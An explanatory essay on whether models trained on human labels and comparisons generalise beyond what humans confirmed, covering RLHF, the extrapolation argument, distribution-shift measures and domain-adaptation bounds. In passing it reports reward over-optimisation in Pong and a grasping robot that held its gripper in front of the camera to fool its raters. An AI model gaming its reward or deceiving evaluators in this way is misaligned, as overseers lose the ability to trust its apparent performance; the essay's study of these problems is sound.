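# Can learning from human-labelled data generalise beyond what humans have confirmed?

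## Learning from human labels, and the argument that it fails far from them

Many machine-learning systems learn from human labels. A label can be a statement of the right answer, as when a radiologist marks the scans that show a tumour; a demonstration of it, as when a programmer writes out a model solution; or a judgement of which of two answers is better, as when a contractor compares two chatbot replies. People can label only a small part of the cases a system will meet, so the system has to extend what it has learned to the rest. Researchers disagree about how far it can do this. According to the extrapolation argument, errors must grow with distance from the labelled cases, and a system built this way recognises patterns but does not learn in general.

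### Supervised learning

Supervised learning is the most direct way to use labels. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with the answer a person gave for it. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It computes an answer for every example, and a loss function measures the mismatch between answer and label as a single number. For a model that sorts inputs into classes, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct class. A probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 10% gives about 2.3. Training then adjusts the parameters many thousands of times, each time in the direction that lowers the average loss, a procedure called gradient descent. The loss is the training signal, the general term for the feedback used in training on how good the model's answers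 are.

A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a model can reach it by memorising them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out in section *4.6. Generalization in Classification* that memorised labels give no guidance on a new example. A model with nothing else to go on might have to guess. François Chollet's Manning textbook defines the purpose of machine learning as accuracy on inputs the model has not seen. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples, train the model on the rest, and score it on the held-out ones. If the held-out examples are independent draws from the same source, the score is a fair estimate of accuracy on further draws. With 10,000 of them, its standard error is at most half a percentage point.

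That guarantee holds only when the held-out cases come from the same source as the training cases. The training distribution is the set of probabilities with which different cases appear in training, and a held-out score is an average over that distribution. Cases from any other distribution are out-of-distribution, and the score does not estimate accuracy on them. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains in *3.6. Generalization* that generalising from one distribution to another requires strong assumptions about how the two are related. Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC) give an extreme example in which an adversary flips every label in the training data and uses the result as the test, so a model that fit the training data perfectly gets every test case wrong.

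A less contrived example is an old story that Yudkowsky retells in *Magical Categories* (2008), warning that it may not be true. Researchers for the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each, and tested it on the other half. It classified every held-out photograph correctly. But when the Pentagon tried it on other photographs, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

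The held-out test in the story was a sound test of performance in the confirmed region, meaning the cases whose answers people have checked and new cases from the same distribution. The Pentagon's photographs were outside that region.

### Learning from human comparisons

Some tasks, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, are easy to judge but hard to demonstrate or to write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a robot to do this backflip from human comparisons alone. A method developed from theirs is now used to train chatbots.

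Their system had a policy, which is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs or actions, usually a trained model. It also had a reward model, a second network that predicted how highly people would rate a piece of behaviour. At first the policy moved the robot at random. The program cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the footage and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, judged them equal, or declined to compare them. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the choices made so far. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error to raise a score, then adjusted the policy to earn more of the predicted reward. The updated policy produced new footage, from which the program cut new pairs of clips for comparison.

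The reward model assigns a number to each moment, and the numbers in a clip add up to its score R. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding scores under which the choices people really made were likely. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random. They trained several reward models at once and put to the person those pairs on which the models disagreed most, though this way of choosing questions made results worse on some tasks.

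A simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience during training, according to OpenAI's own account, *Learning from human preferences* (2017). Nine hundred pairs of such short clips amount to at most an hour of footage, so for nearly all of the robot's practice, its score came from the reward model's estimate of what a person would have said. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

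Christiano and colleagues questioned the human throughout training. When they instead asked all the questions at the start, the resulting policy sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, it learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. This is an early instance of reward over-optimisation, in which a policy raises its predicted score while the behaviour people wanted gets no better or gets worse.

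Language-model developers took over the method as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard sequence. A model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It then learns to imitate demonstrations that people have written. After that, people compare pairs of answers. In one of the survey's examples the question is who the South African president is; one answer is "Jacob Zuma", the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, and the person preferred the second. A reward model learns from many such choices, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

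average predicted reward − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model).

KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and τ sets how strongly the penalty discourages that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that moves far from its starting point may exploit the imperfections.

A reward model also has a held-out score, the share of fresh human comparisons that it predicts correctly. This score has the same limit as before, and training adds a complication by changing the cases. People compared answers from one version of the language model, and reinforcement learning produces another version with different answers. If these answers fall where labels are scarce, the learned reward may extrapolate wrongly, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the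 theory of deep learning. Research reviewed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) supports this, finding that high accuracy on comparisons from the original distribution does not reliably lead to good behaviour after training. Developers cannot label every case, since even well-funded projects collect at most some hundreds of thousands of judgements, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) estimates.

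### The extrapolation argument in five steps

1. Human labels, or models of them, are the learner's only evidence about which answers are right.
2. Where there are no labels, inductive bias decides the answer. (Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the training data equally well.)
3. The further a case lies from the labelled ones, the less reason there is to expect the bias to be right, so errors grow with distance.
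4. A general learner must do well, or correct itself, far from what people have shown it.
5. So these systems recognise patterns and are not general learners.

Different people defend different steps, and few defend all five. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, holds versions of the first three but clearly not the fifth, since he worries about a superintelligent machine that has learned the wrong goal.

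The first step of the argument is that a learner gets only the examples and their labels, not the concept the person had in mind when labelling them. Yudkowsky describes this as the concept casting a shadow on the examples, with the learner receiving only the shadow. If a consideration played no part in the labelling, the learner can't pick it up from the labels. For example, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because life support did not exist then.

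Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that an expert who judges a plan before anyone has tried it can reward only what the expert already appreciates, so the system cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue. A system can also fool its raters. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp objects instead held its gripper between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp them. Step 1 would fail for a learner with evidence from another source, such as a checkable reward, which is a training signal that a program computes without a human judging each answer. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

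**Step 2.** Labels alone cannot determine the answers for unlabelled cases. Suppose a rule answers yes or no from three yes-or-no features. There are eight possible cases, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Labels for five cases leave eight rules that fit perfectly, and on each remaining case four of them answer yes and four answer no. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* concludes more generally, in section 7.6, *Limitations*, that learning from data alone is impossible and that "you need a bias".

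Yudkowsky's example is a machine that has seen labelled pictures of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, and then meets a molecule in the shape of a smiley face. Two rules fit the labelled pictures equally well, one that counts the molecule as a smile and one that does not. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said in Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems in the training data, but that nothing in it favours a solution that generalises well over one that generalises badly. Where networks do generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting them until they did. Refuting step 2 would require a learner that has no preference among the rules that fit the labelled data but still predicts unlabelled cases better than chance.

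**Step 3.** The closest thing to a proof comes from political science. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) examines "what if" questions far from any data. For example, US records can support an estimate of how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same statistical model will also produce a figure for a rise of 200 points, but that figure would not be credible.

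Their proof takes two models that agree at a point x* in the middle of the data. It assumes that neither model's prediction can change faster than some fixed rate, L₁ for the first and L₂ for the second, per unit of distance. At a new point x, the two predictions can then differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × (distance from x to x*).

The amount by which equally good models can disagree therefore grows in proportion to distance, and we cannot tell from the data which of them to trust. This establishes the first half of step 3, about reasons. It does not by itself establish the second half, about errors, because a model that happens to have the right form will be accurate at any distance.

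The second half of the argument also has defenders. In the 2021 forum post *The Extrapolation Problem*, the pseudonymous writer lsusr described training data as points in a bounded region and said that today's neural networks perform well inside it but break down outside. On this view, more data widens the region but doesn't improve performance beyond it. One commenter replied that a network can learn a good bias from broad pretraining, and that this bias might be right even far outside the region. Error rates that stayed level as cases moved further from the training data would be evidence against step 3, provided the measure of distance was fixed before the test.

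**Step 4.** The argument now moves from labelled data to general learning, which Sutton thinks must continue while a system is in use because the world is too big for anyone to teach it everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning the habits of particular clients and colleagues, and a machine would have to do the same. Patel objected that language models already correct themselves to some extent, since a model can drop a wrong approach partway through a mathematics problem and start again. This did not persuade Sutton, who thinks the models do not change when something unexpected happens to them.

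In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar requirement by considering safety. Some features of any domain will be missing from the training data, so developers who train a system for a month and then release a frozen copy can guarantee nothing about it without strong assumptions about that data. The system may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Limiting the number of mistakes requires frequent feedback after release. If people check a random 1% of decisions, the system makes about a hundred bad decisions for each one it learns from. Step 4 would look too strict if people, the standard example of general learners, also failed far from their own experience and did not recover.

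**Step 5.** Sutton concludes that large language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but do not have one themselves. In *The Extrapolation Problem*, lsusr argues from step 3 that today's networks cannot solve problems that require extrapolation, whatever their size, although lsusr thought some other designs could. Unusually for this debate, lsusr also names a result that would disprove the argument: a GPT model that produced schematics for a transistor from training data no later than 1930, seventeen years before anyone built one. Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have defended related positions.

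## What it means for a case to lie outside the training data

Step 3 of the extrapolation argument relies on a distance from the labelled cases. That distance was easy to measure in King and Zeng's example because inflation is a single number. Photographs and questions to a chatbot have no built-in scale. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure their distance from the training data, but disagree even about whether an ordinary test photograph lies outside it.

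### The convex hull

A computer stores each case as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The convex hull of a training set is the smallest convex set that contains all its points. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) gives an equivalent test: a point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. On the usual definition, a model interpolates when it answers for a point inside the hull and extrapolates when the point is outside.

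Many researchers took it for granted that models do well while they interpolate and get worse once they extrapolate. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that this cannot be right, because above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. A point is outside as soon as there is one direction in which it is more extreme than every training point, and extra dimensions supply more directions in which to be extreme. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, where d is large, a training set needs about

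2^(d/2) / d

points before it is likely to enclose a new one. In 100 dimensions that is about eleven trillion.

The same is true of real photographs. Balestriero and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, to turn each image into 512 numbers. They picked some of these numbers at random and counted how many of 100,000 test images fell inside the hull of the training images. About 90% did when they used 10 of the numbers, about 26% with 20, and about 1% with 30. By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on almost every picture, including the ones they classify correctly.

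Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every test image in two standard collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, lies outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, this also held in a late layer of a trained network, where 64 numbers describe each image. Even the furthest CIFAR-10 image was only about a quarter of the hull's diameter away from it, and Yousefzadeh calls the task moderate extrapolation.

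The main reply came from Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. Imagine two training points on a curved road. A driver going from one to the other would pass a new point on the road between them, but that point is outside their convex hull because it is not on the straight line that joins them. Bonnasse-Gahot suspected that the activity inside a trained network lies along a similarly curved surface, with far fewer dimensions than the layer has units. He tested this by training networks on the same two image collections, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer. He then trained a second network, called an autoencoder, to compress those 128 activity levels into a few numbers and reconstruct them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify as accurately from the reconstruction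 as from the actual activity. In this compressed space, nearly all the test images were inside the convex hull of the training images.

The two sides measured different spaces, so both sets of results can be correct. Balestriero and colleagues, like Yousefzadeh, used a layer's numbers directly, while Bonnasse-Gahot first flattened out the curve. Whether a case falls inside the hull also seems unlikely to settle much, because it depends more on the number of dimensions than on the case. With tens of thousands of training points, a hull in four dimensions will enclose almost any similar point, and a hull in 500 dimensions will enclose almost none.

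Bonnasse-Gahot's more useful finding came from a compressed space of 16 numbers, where about half the test images were inside the hull and half outside. In that space, an image's distance from the nearest training image was a better guide to whether the network classified it correctly than whether it was inside the hull. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly, and images inside it but far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified. This gives step 3 limited support. The networks were small, one type gave less consistent results on CIFAR-10, and all the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment covers only small distances.

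### What can change between training and use

A new photograph from the same source as the training photographs is a sample from the training distribution, even if it lies outside the convex hull of the training data. More serious problems arise when the distribution changes, which can happen in several ways.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. The model was trained on people in West Virginia and was right 70% of the time there, but only 61% of the time in Maryland. One possible reason is that Maryland has a larger share of people from groups that were already hard to predict in West Virginia. If so, developers can retrain the model on the old data and give those groups more weight.

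The right answer for the same input can also change. Two people with identical census entries might have different chances of a job in the two states. The old labels are then misleading, and the developers need either new labels from Maryland or some further fact about each person that explains the difference.

Finally, Maryland may have kinds of people who do not appear in the West Virginia data at all. This is a change of support. The support of a distribution is the set of cases that have any chance of appearing under it. Researchers usually call both changes in frequency and changes of support "covariate shift", and call a change in the right answer "concept shift".

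The last two kinds of change are hard to measure together, because checking whether the right answer has changed means comparing the old and new answers for the same input, and inputs outside the old support have no old answer. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the standard definition of concept shift fails for such inputs. The training distribution doesn't specify their answers, so the measured shift can take any value, and no sample can determine it. Chen and Xia instead compare each new case with nearby training cases and base an error bound on that comparison. But deciding which cases are nearby again raises the problem of choosing a distance between cases.

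### Measures of distance

Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of cases. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of a camera's training photographs and 50% of the photographs it takes in use, and nothing else differs. The gap is largest for the set of night-time photographs, so the total variation is 0.50 − 0.01 = 0.49.

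KL divergence, which RLHF uses as a penalty, compares the two probabilities of each case as a ratio:

KL(P‖Q) = average of ln( P(x) / Q(x) ) over cases x drawn from P.

If P is the distribution of photographs the camera takes in use and Q is the distribution of its training photographs, the KL divergence of P from Q is 1.61 nats. Swapping P and Q gives 0.64, because KL divergence is not symmetrical. If the training set had no night-time pictures, the total variation would rise only from 0.49 to 0.50, but the KL divergence of P from Q would become infinite, because the ratio for a night-time picture would have a zero denominator. Unlike total variation, KL divergence is therefore very sensitive to a change of support.

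Neither measure depends on how far the new cases are from the training cases. If two distributions have no cases in common, the set of cases that can occur under the first has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second. The total variation is therefore 1, its maximum, whatever the cases are. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate this with points spread along two parallel line segments. However narrow the gap between the segments, the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. *Geometrical Insights for Implicit Generative Modeling* (2017) explains that the formulas for both contain only probabilities, with no term for the distance between cases. By both measures, 11-digit sums and 20-digit sums are thus equally remote for a model trained on 10-digit sums. This is a problem for testing step 3, because errors cannot grow with a distance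 that is already at its maximum.

Arjovsky and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far, on average, probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the parallel segments, it equals the gap between them. To use it, someone must first decide how far apart any two individual cases are.

In practice developers have samples and not probabilities, and a common way to compare two samples is to train a classifier to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. Mix equal numbers of cases from the two datasets, label each case with the dataset it came from, train a classifier on part of the mixture, and score it on the rest. An accuracy near 50% means that the classifier found no difference, though a better one might. The highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is

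(1 + total variation) / 2,

which follows from a theorem in Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*. For the camera it is 74.5%. The score is total variation in other units, so it has the same blind spot. Two datasets that do not overlap can both be separated perfectly at any distance.

Another weakness of the classifier's score is that it may reflect an irrelevant difference. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which of three large collections of web images a picture came from. It was right 84.7% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing, and even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Twenty human experts averaged 45.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, traced much of the difference to image resolution. The collections contain photographs of different original sizes, and shrinking them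 all to one size leaves faint marks that a network can detect. When Saleknia and Sabokrou instead had a program group the pictures by features that mostly reflect their content, the groups matched the three collections hardly better than chance.

That comparison is a little unfair to Liu and He. Sorting pictures without being told where any of them came from is harder than classifying them after training on labelled examples, and Liu and He still got 78% with a simple classifier that used features another network had learned without those labels. But the three collections clearly look much further apart under one description of the images than under another.

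All these measures compare whole distributions or datasets, whereas the distance to the nearest training example applies to a single case. Like the Wasserstein distance, it keeps increasing as the case moves away. It also depends heavily on how the case is described. For example, changing a cat's colour in a photograph, or moving the cat to the other side of the picture, leaves it the same cat to a person but, as Yousefzadeh notes, shifts the image a long way in pixel space.

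Measuring similarity using the network itself can work better. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) treats two images as similar if they would push the network's parameters in similar directions during training. A network trained on handwritten digits was more accurate on printed digits that were more similar, by this measure, to its training data. This is somewhat circular, because the similarities come from the same trained network whose errors they are supposed to predict. If the network has not learned which features identify a 7, a printed 7 may also come out as dissimilar to the handwritten ones.

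### Four cases

A new cat photograph from the same source as the training photographs is almost certainly outside their convex hull in pixel space. But the distribution has not changed, so total variation and KL divergence are both zero, and a classifier trained to tell the new photographs from the training ones could only guess. The case is well within the confirmed region. Using the hull to define "outside" would weaken the extrapolation argument, because image classifiers do well on such photographs, and that would count against step 3.

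**Adding 20-digit numbers after training on 10-digit ones.** No 20-digit sum could occur in training, so this is a change of support. The size of the change depends on how the numbers are represented. As quantities, the new numbers are at least a billion times larger than any in the training data. As rows of 20 digits, with zeros in front of the shorter numbers, they vary in ten places where the training data always had a zero. Ord calls this second case "hyperpolation" because the new points lie outside the flat subspace that contains all the training data. Extrapolation, in Ord's sense, goes beyond the training data but stays within that subspace.

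Children learn to add one column at a time, and the new, longer sums contain no new kinds of column. Each column has two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 kinds, and a large set of 10-digit sums will include them all. A learner that had picked up the column method would only need to repeat it for more columns.

A case can lie outside the training data because it combines familiar parts in a new way. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) cites an image classifier that failed to recognise cows on a beach because it had learned to rely on backgrounds such as grass. Suppose that half the training photographs show cows on grass and half show camels on sand, while in use half show cows on sand and half show camels on grass. The proportions of animals and of backgrounds are unchanged, so the total variation for each is 0. But none of the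 pairs seen in use appeared in training, so the total variation for pairs is 1. Models that write programs meet a similar change when a task calls for familiar operations in an order they have not seen.

The kind of change in this example depends on how the input is described. For a model that uses the whole picture, the support has changed but the right answers have not, since a cow on sand should still be labelled "cow". If a model looks only at the background, the inputs are the same as before, but the right answer for "sand" has changed from camel to cow. Ye and colleagues call this second case a correlation shift. They compared correlation shifts with shifts that introduce new features, and found that most methods designed to handle new distributions beat ordinary training on at most one of the two.

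How far a case lies from the training data depends on how the cases are represented, so step 3 makes a definite prediction only once someone has chosen a representation. Without that choice, a critic could describe almost any failure as far away, and an enthusiast could describe almost any success as nearby.

A case can closely resemble the training data even when no person can check its answer. Suppose a hospital asks its doctors, for each patient treated with one drug, whether another drug would have worked better, and a model learns from thousands of these judgements. A new patient resembles hundreds of the earlier ones in every recorded respect, so by all the measures above, this case is as close to the training data as a case can be. Yet nobody can observe what would have happened to this patient on the other drug. If the doctors share a mistaken belief about the other drug, the model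 will probably repeat the mistake and still get an excellent held-out score, because that score measures agreement with the doctors.

Being unfamiliar is therefore different from being uncheckable by humans. The 20-digit sum and the cow on the beach are unfamiliar, but anyone with a pencil can check the sum, and even a child can check the cow. In the drug case, the patient is familiar but humans can't check the answer. The remedies also differ. More labelled examples of long sums or cows on beaches would bring those cases into the confirmed region, but the hospital would learn nothing more about the drug from another thousand judgements by the same doctors.

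## What the training data can and cannot guarantee elsewhere

Philosophers debated step 2 of the extrapolation argument long before machine learning. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting bread to nourish us tomorrow because it has nourished us every day so far. Logic alone doesn't justify it, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. Experience doesn't justify it either. The future has resembled the past before, but relying on that record assumes that the resemblance will continue, which is what we were trying to show. Hume concluded that people reason this way out of habit, though he didn't advise them to stop.

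Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if the future resembles the past, it can do so in many incompatible ways. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald dug up after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

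Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to dismiss it. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own answer was that we trust the words that have served in many past predictions, which describes our inductive bias well but hardly justifies it.

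### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a theorem that gives Hume's point an exact form. Take a finite set of cases and a finite number k of possible answers. Fix any set of correctly labelled training cases, and score a learner only on cases outside that set, counting each answer as right or wrong. Now average its error over every possible way of assigning answers to all the cases that agrees with the labels, giving each assignment equal weight. The average error is

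1 − 1/k

for every learner. With yes-or-no answers it is 50%.

The earlier example of three yes-or-no features shows why. The labels left three cases open, and there are eight ways to fill them in. Suppose a learner predicts yes, yes, no. One way matches all three predictions, three differ in one place, three differ in two, and one differs in all three. The learner therefore makes an average of 1.5 mistakes in three, and any other prediction gives the same average. A learner that predicted the opposite of the pattern in its training data would do just as well on average as one that followed it.

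This result depends mainly on the equal weighting. Nearly all the assignments in the average have no pattern. For 1,000 yes-or-no cases there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ computer programs shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one assignment in 2¹⁰⁰ has a description more than 10% shorter than a plain list of the answers. Weighting all assignments equally assumes that the answers are coin flips, and past coin flips carry no information about future ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the problems people care about, by contrast, share a great deal of structure, and that the inductive biases of neural networks suit that structure.

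The theorem supports step 2, since a learner can beat chance on unlabelled cases only if its bias suits the world it is in. It doesn't support step 3. In the coin-flip world, the expected error is 50% on every unlabelled case, however far it is from the training data. Errors can depend on distance only if nearby cases tend to have similar answers, which is itself an assumption about the world.

### Guarantees inside the confirmed region

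When new cases come from the training distribution, useful guarantees do exist. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, give one for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of N rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the chosen rule exceeds its error on n labelled examples by at most

√( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n ).

For a million rules, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, this comes to 3 percentage points.

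This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because the formula limits only the gap between a rule's error on the examples and its error on new cases. If the answers were coin flips, hardly any of the million rules would get much more than half of the 10,000 examples right, and the guarantee would be that they do about as badly on new cases. A rule from the list that got 98% right would then be an extremely unlikely coincidence, but Hume would have pointed out that a sceptic could still believe it was one.

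Once the distribution changes, the guarantee needs a further term for the size of the change.

### What total variation can guarantee

The simplest such term uses total variation, the largest-gap measure from the previous section. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in training and q(x) its probability in use. Let ℓ(x) be the model's loss on the case, a number between 0 and B, and assume that the right answer to each case stays the same. The average loss over a distribution is called the risk, so

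test risk − training risk = the sum over all x of (q(x) − p(x)) × ℓ(x).

Cases that have become rarer contribute zero or less, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. For the cases that have become more common, ℓ(x) is at most B, and the increases in their probabilities add up to exactly the total variation. Therefore

test risk ≤ training risk + B × (total variation).

Suppose a model makes mistakes on 2% of the training distribution, each mistake counts as a loss of 1, and the total variation between the training distribution and the distribution in use is 0.1. Its error in use is then at most 2% + 10% = 12%. If none of the cases in use could have occurred in training, the total variation is 1 and the limit is 102%, which every model meets. For a model trained on 10-digit sums, the limit therefore guarantees nothing even about 11-digit sums.

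The same reasoning gives a lower limit, which is the training risk minus B times the total variation. In the 12% example, the error in use could be anything from 0% to 12%. For the earlier camera, whose share of night-time photographs rises from 1% to 50%, the total variation is 0.49, so a model with 2% error in training could have an error of up to 51% in use. If it fails on every night-time photograph, its error will rise to about 50.5%. But if all its mistakes are on daytime photographs, its error will fall to about 1%, even though the distance between the distributions is the same.

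As in the West Virginia example, developers can give the camera's rare group more weight, here by counting each night-time photograph in the training set 50 times. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes two drawbacks of this reweighting. The estimates become very noisy because a few examples carry most of the weight, and the method cannot be used where the training data do not cover the new cases, as is typical in problems with many dimensions.

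### Adding the learner to the bound

Total variation takes no account of what kind of model is being trained. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, found a way to include it. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from one group's labelled email and then has to work for a new user. Let H be the set of rules the learner can choose from. For every rule in H,

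error on new mail ≤ error on old mail + ½d + λ.

A held-out test estimates the error on old mail.

The quantity d, called a divergence, measures the change that matters to this learner. Any two rules in H disagree about some fraction of the old mail and some fraction of the new mail. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of rules. This half is never larger than the total variation and can be much smaller. For example, if no new message exactly repeats an old one, the total variation is 1, but simple word-counting rules may still disagree about as often on the new mail as on the old. The bound can then be useful even though the support has changed. Estimating d also requires no labels from the new user, since disagreements can be counted on unlabelled mail.

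The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on old and new mail that any single rule in H achieves. If the two users have opposite ideas of spam, no rule will suit both, and λ will be large.

The proof compares the trained filter with the rule that achieves λ, called the joint rule here. The filter's error rate on new mail is at most the joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on new mail than on old mail. On old mail, the two can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding these up gives the bound. If the filter is wrong on 2% of old mail, the joint rule is wrong on 1% of old mail and 2% of new mail, and ½d = 0.1, then the filter's error rate on new mail is at most 2% + 10% + 3% = 15%.

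Developers cannot calculate λ without labels from the new user. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) found a term of this kind, which unlabelled data cannot estimate, in most of the bounds they reviewed. The inductive bias of step 2 enters the mathematics through this term, because the guarantee depends on H containing a rule that works on both the original and the new data, and the labelled data cannot show that it does. A larger H is more likely to contain such a rule, but it also has more pairs of rules that could behave differently on the new data, so enlarging H does not necessarily solve the problem. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with two samples that are mixed together. Straight-line classifiers can't tell the samples apart, while curved ones can, so the divergence is much larger for the curved ones.

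The bound is also very loose for large models. Estimating the divergence from samples adds a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label with every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. It is three for straight lines dividing a plane. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a million unlabelled messages from each side, the penalty in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem is about 68 percentage points, and large neural networks generally have far higher VC dimensions.

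Later versions replace the divergence with other measures. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, derive a bound whose middle term is at most √(2 × KL divergence). A KL divergence of 0.005 nats adds 10 percentage points. The camera's 1.61 nats would add 179 percentage points, which makes this form useless for the camera, whereas total variation gave 51%. Wang and Mao keep λ, though they note that it can be far too pessimistic.

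### A bound that rises with distance

None of these bounds depends directly on how far a new case lies from the nearest labelled one. A bound that does so needs an assumption of smoothness. Suppose that the model's prediction changes by at most L_model per unit of distance, and the true answer by at most L_truth. Let x be a new case and x₀ the nearest labelled case. To get from the model's prediction at x to the truth at x, we can go by way of x₀:

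- from the prediction at x to the prediction at x₀, a change of at most L_model × distance;
- from the prediction at x₀ to the truth at x₀, which is the model's error there;
- from the truth at x₀ to the truth at x, a change of at most L_truth × distance.

Adding these gives

error at x ≤ error at x₀ + (L_model + L_truth) × distance.

This limit has the same form as King and Zeng's result about two models that agree in the middle of the data, except that the truth replaces one of the models. The limit rises steadily, as expected from step 3, whereas total variation jumps to its maximum as soon as a case leaves the support.

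In the standard atmosphere, an idealised profile that engineers use, air temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre up to a height of 11 kilometres and then stays constant up to 20. Suppose, for example, that a balloon takes measurements up to 5 kilometres, and a model fits a straight line through them with no error. The model and the truth each change by at most 6.5 °C per kilometre, so the error can grow by at most 13 °C for each kilometre above that height. This gives a limit of 65 °C at 10 kilometres, where the actual error is zero, and 195 °C at 20 kilometres, where the actual error is 58.5 °C.

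The straight line is exact for 6 kilometres beyond the last measurement, then starts to go wrong at the height where the physics changes. The balloon's data cannot show where that height is. Data cannot determine L_truth either, because measurements at separate points cannot rule out steep changes between them, so someone has to supply its value from other knowledge.

### Why a rising limit does not mean a rising error

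As the distance grows, the smoothness bound rises, so someone who knows only the labels, the two rates of change and the distance can guarantee less and less accuracy. The error itself need not rise, because an upper bound is compatible with any smaller error. The column method of addition, for example, stays exact however long the sums become.

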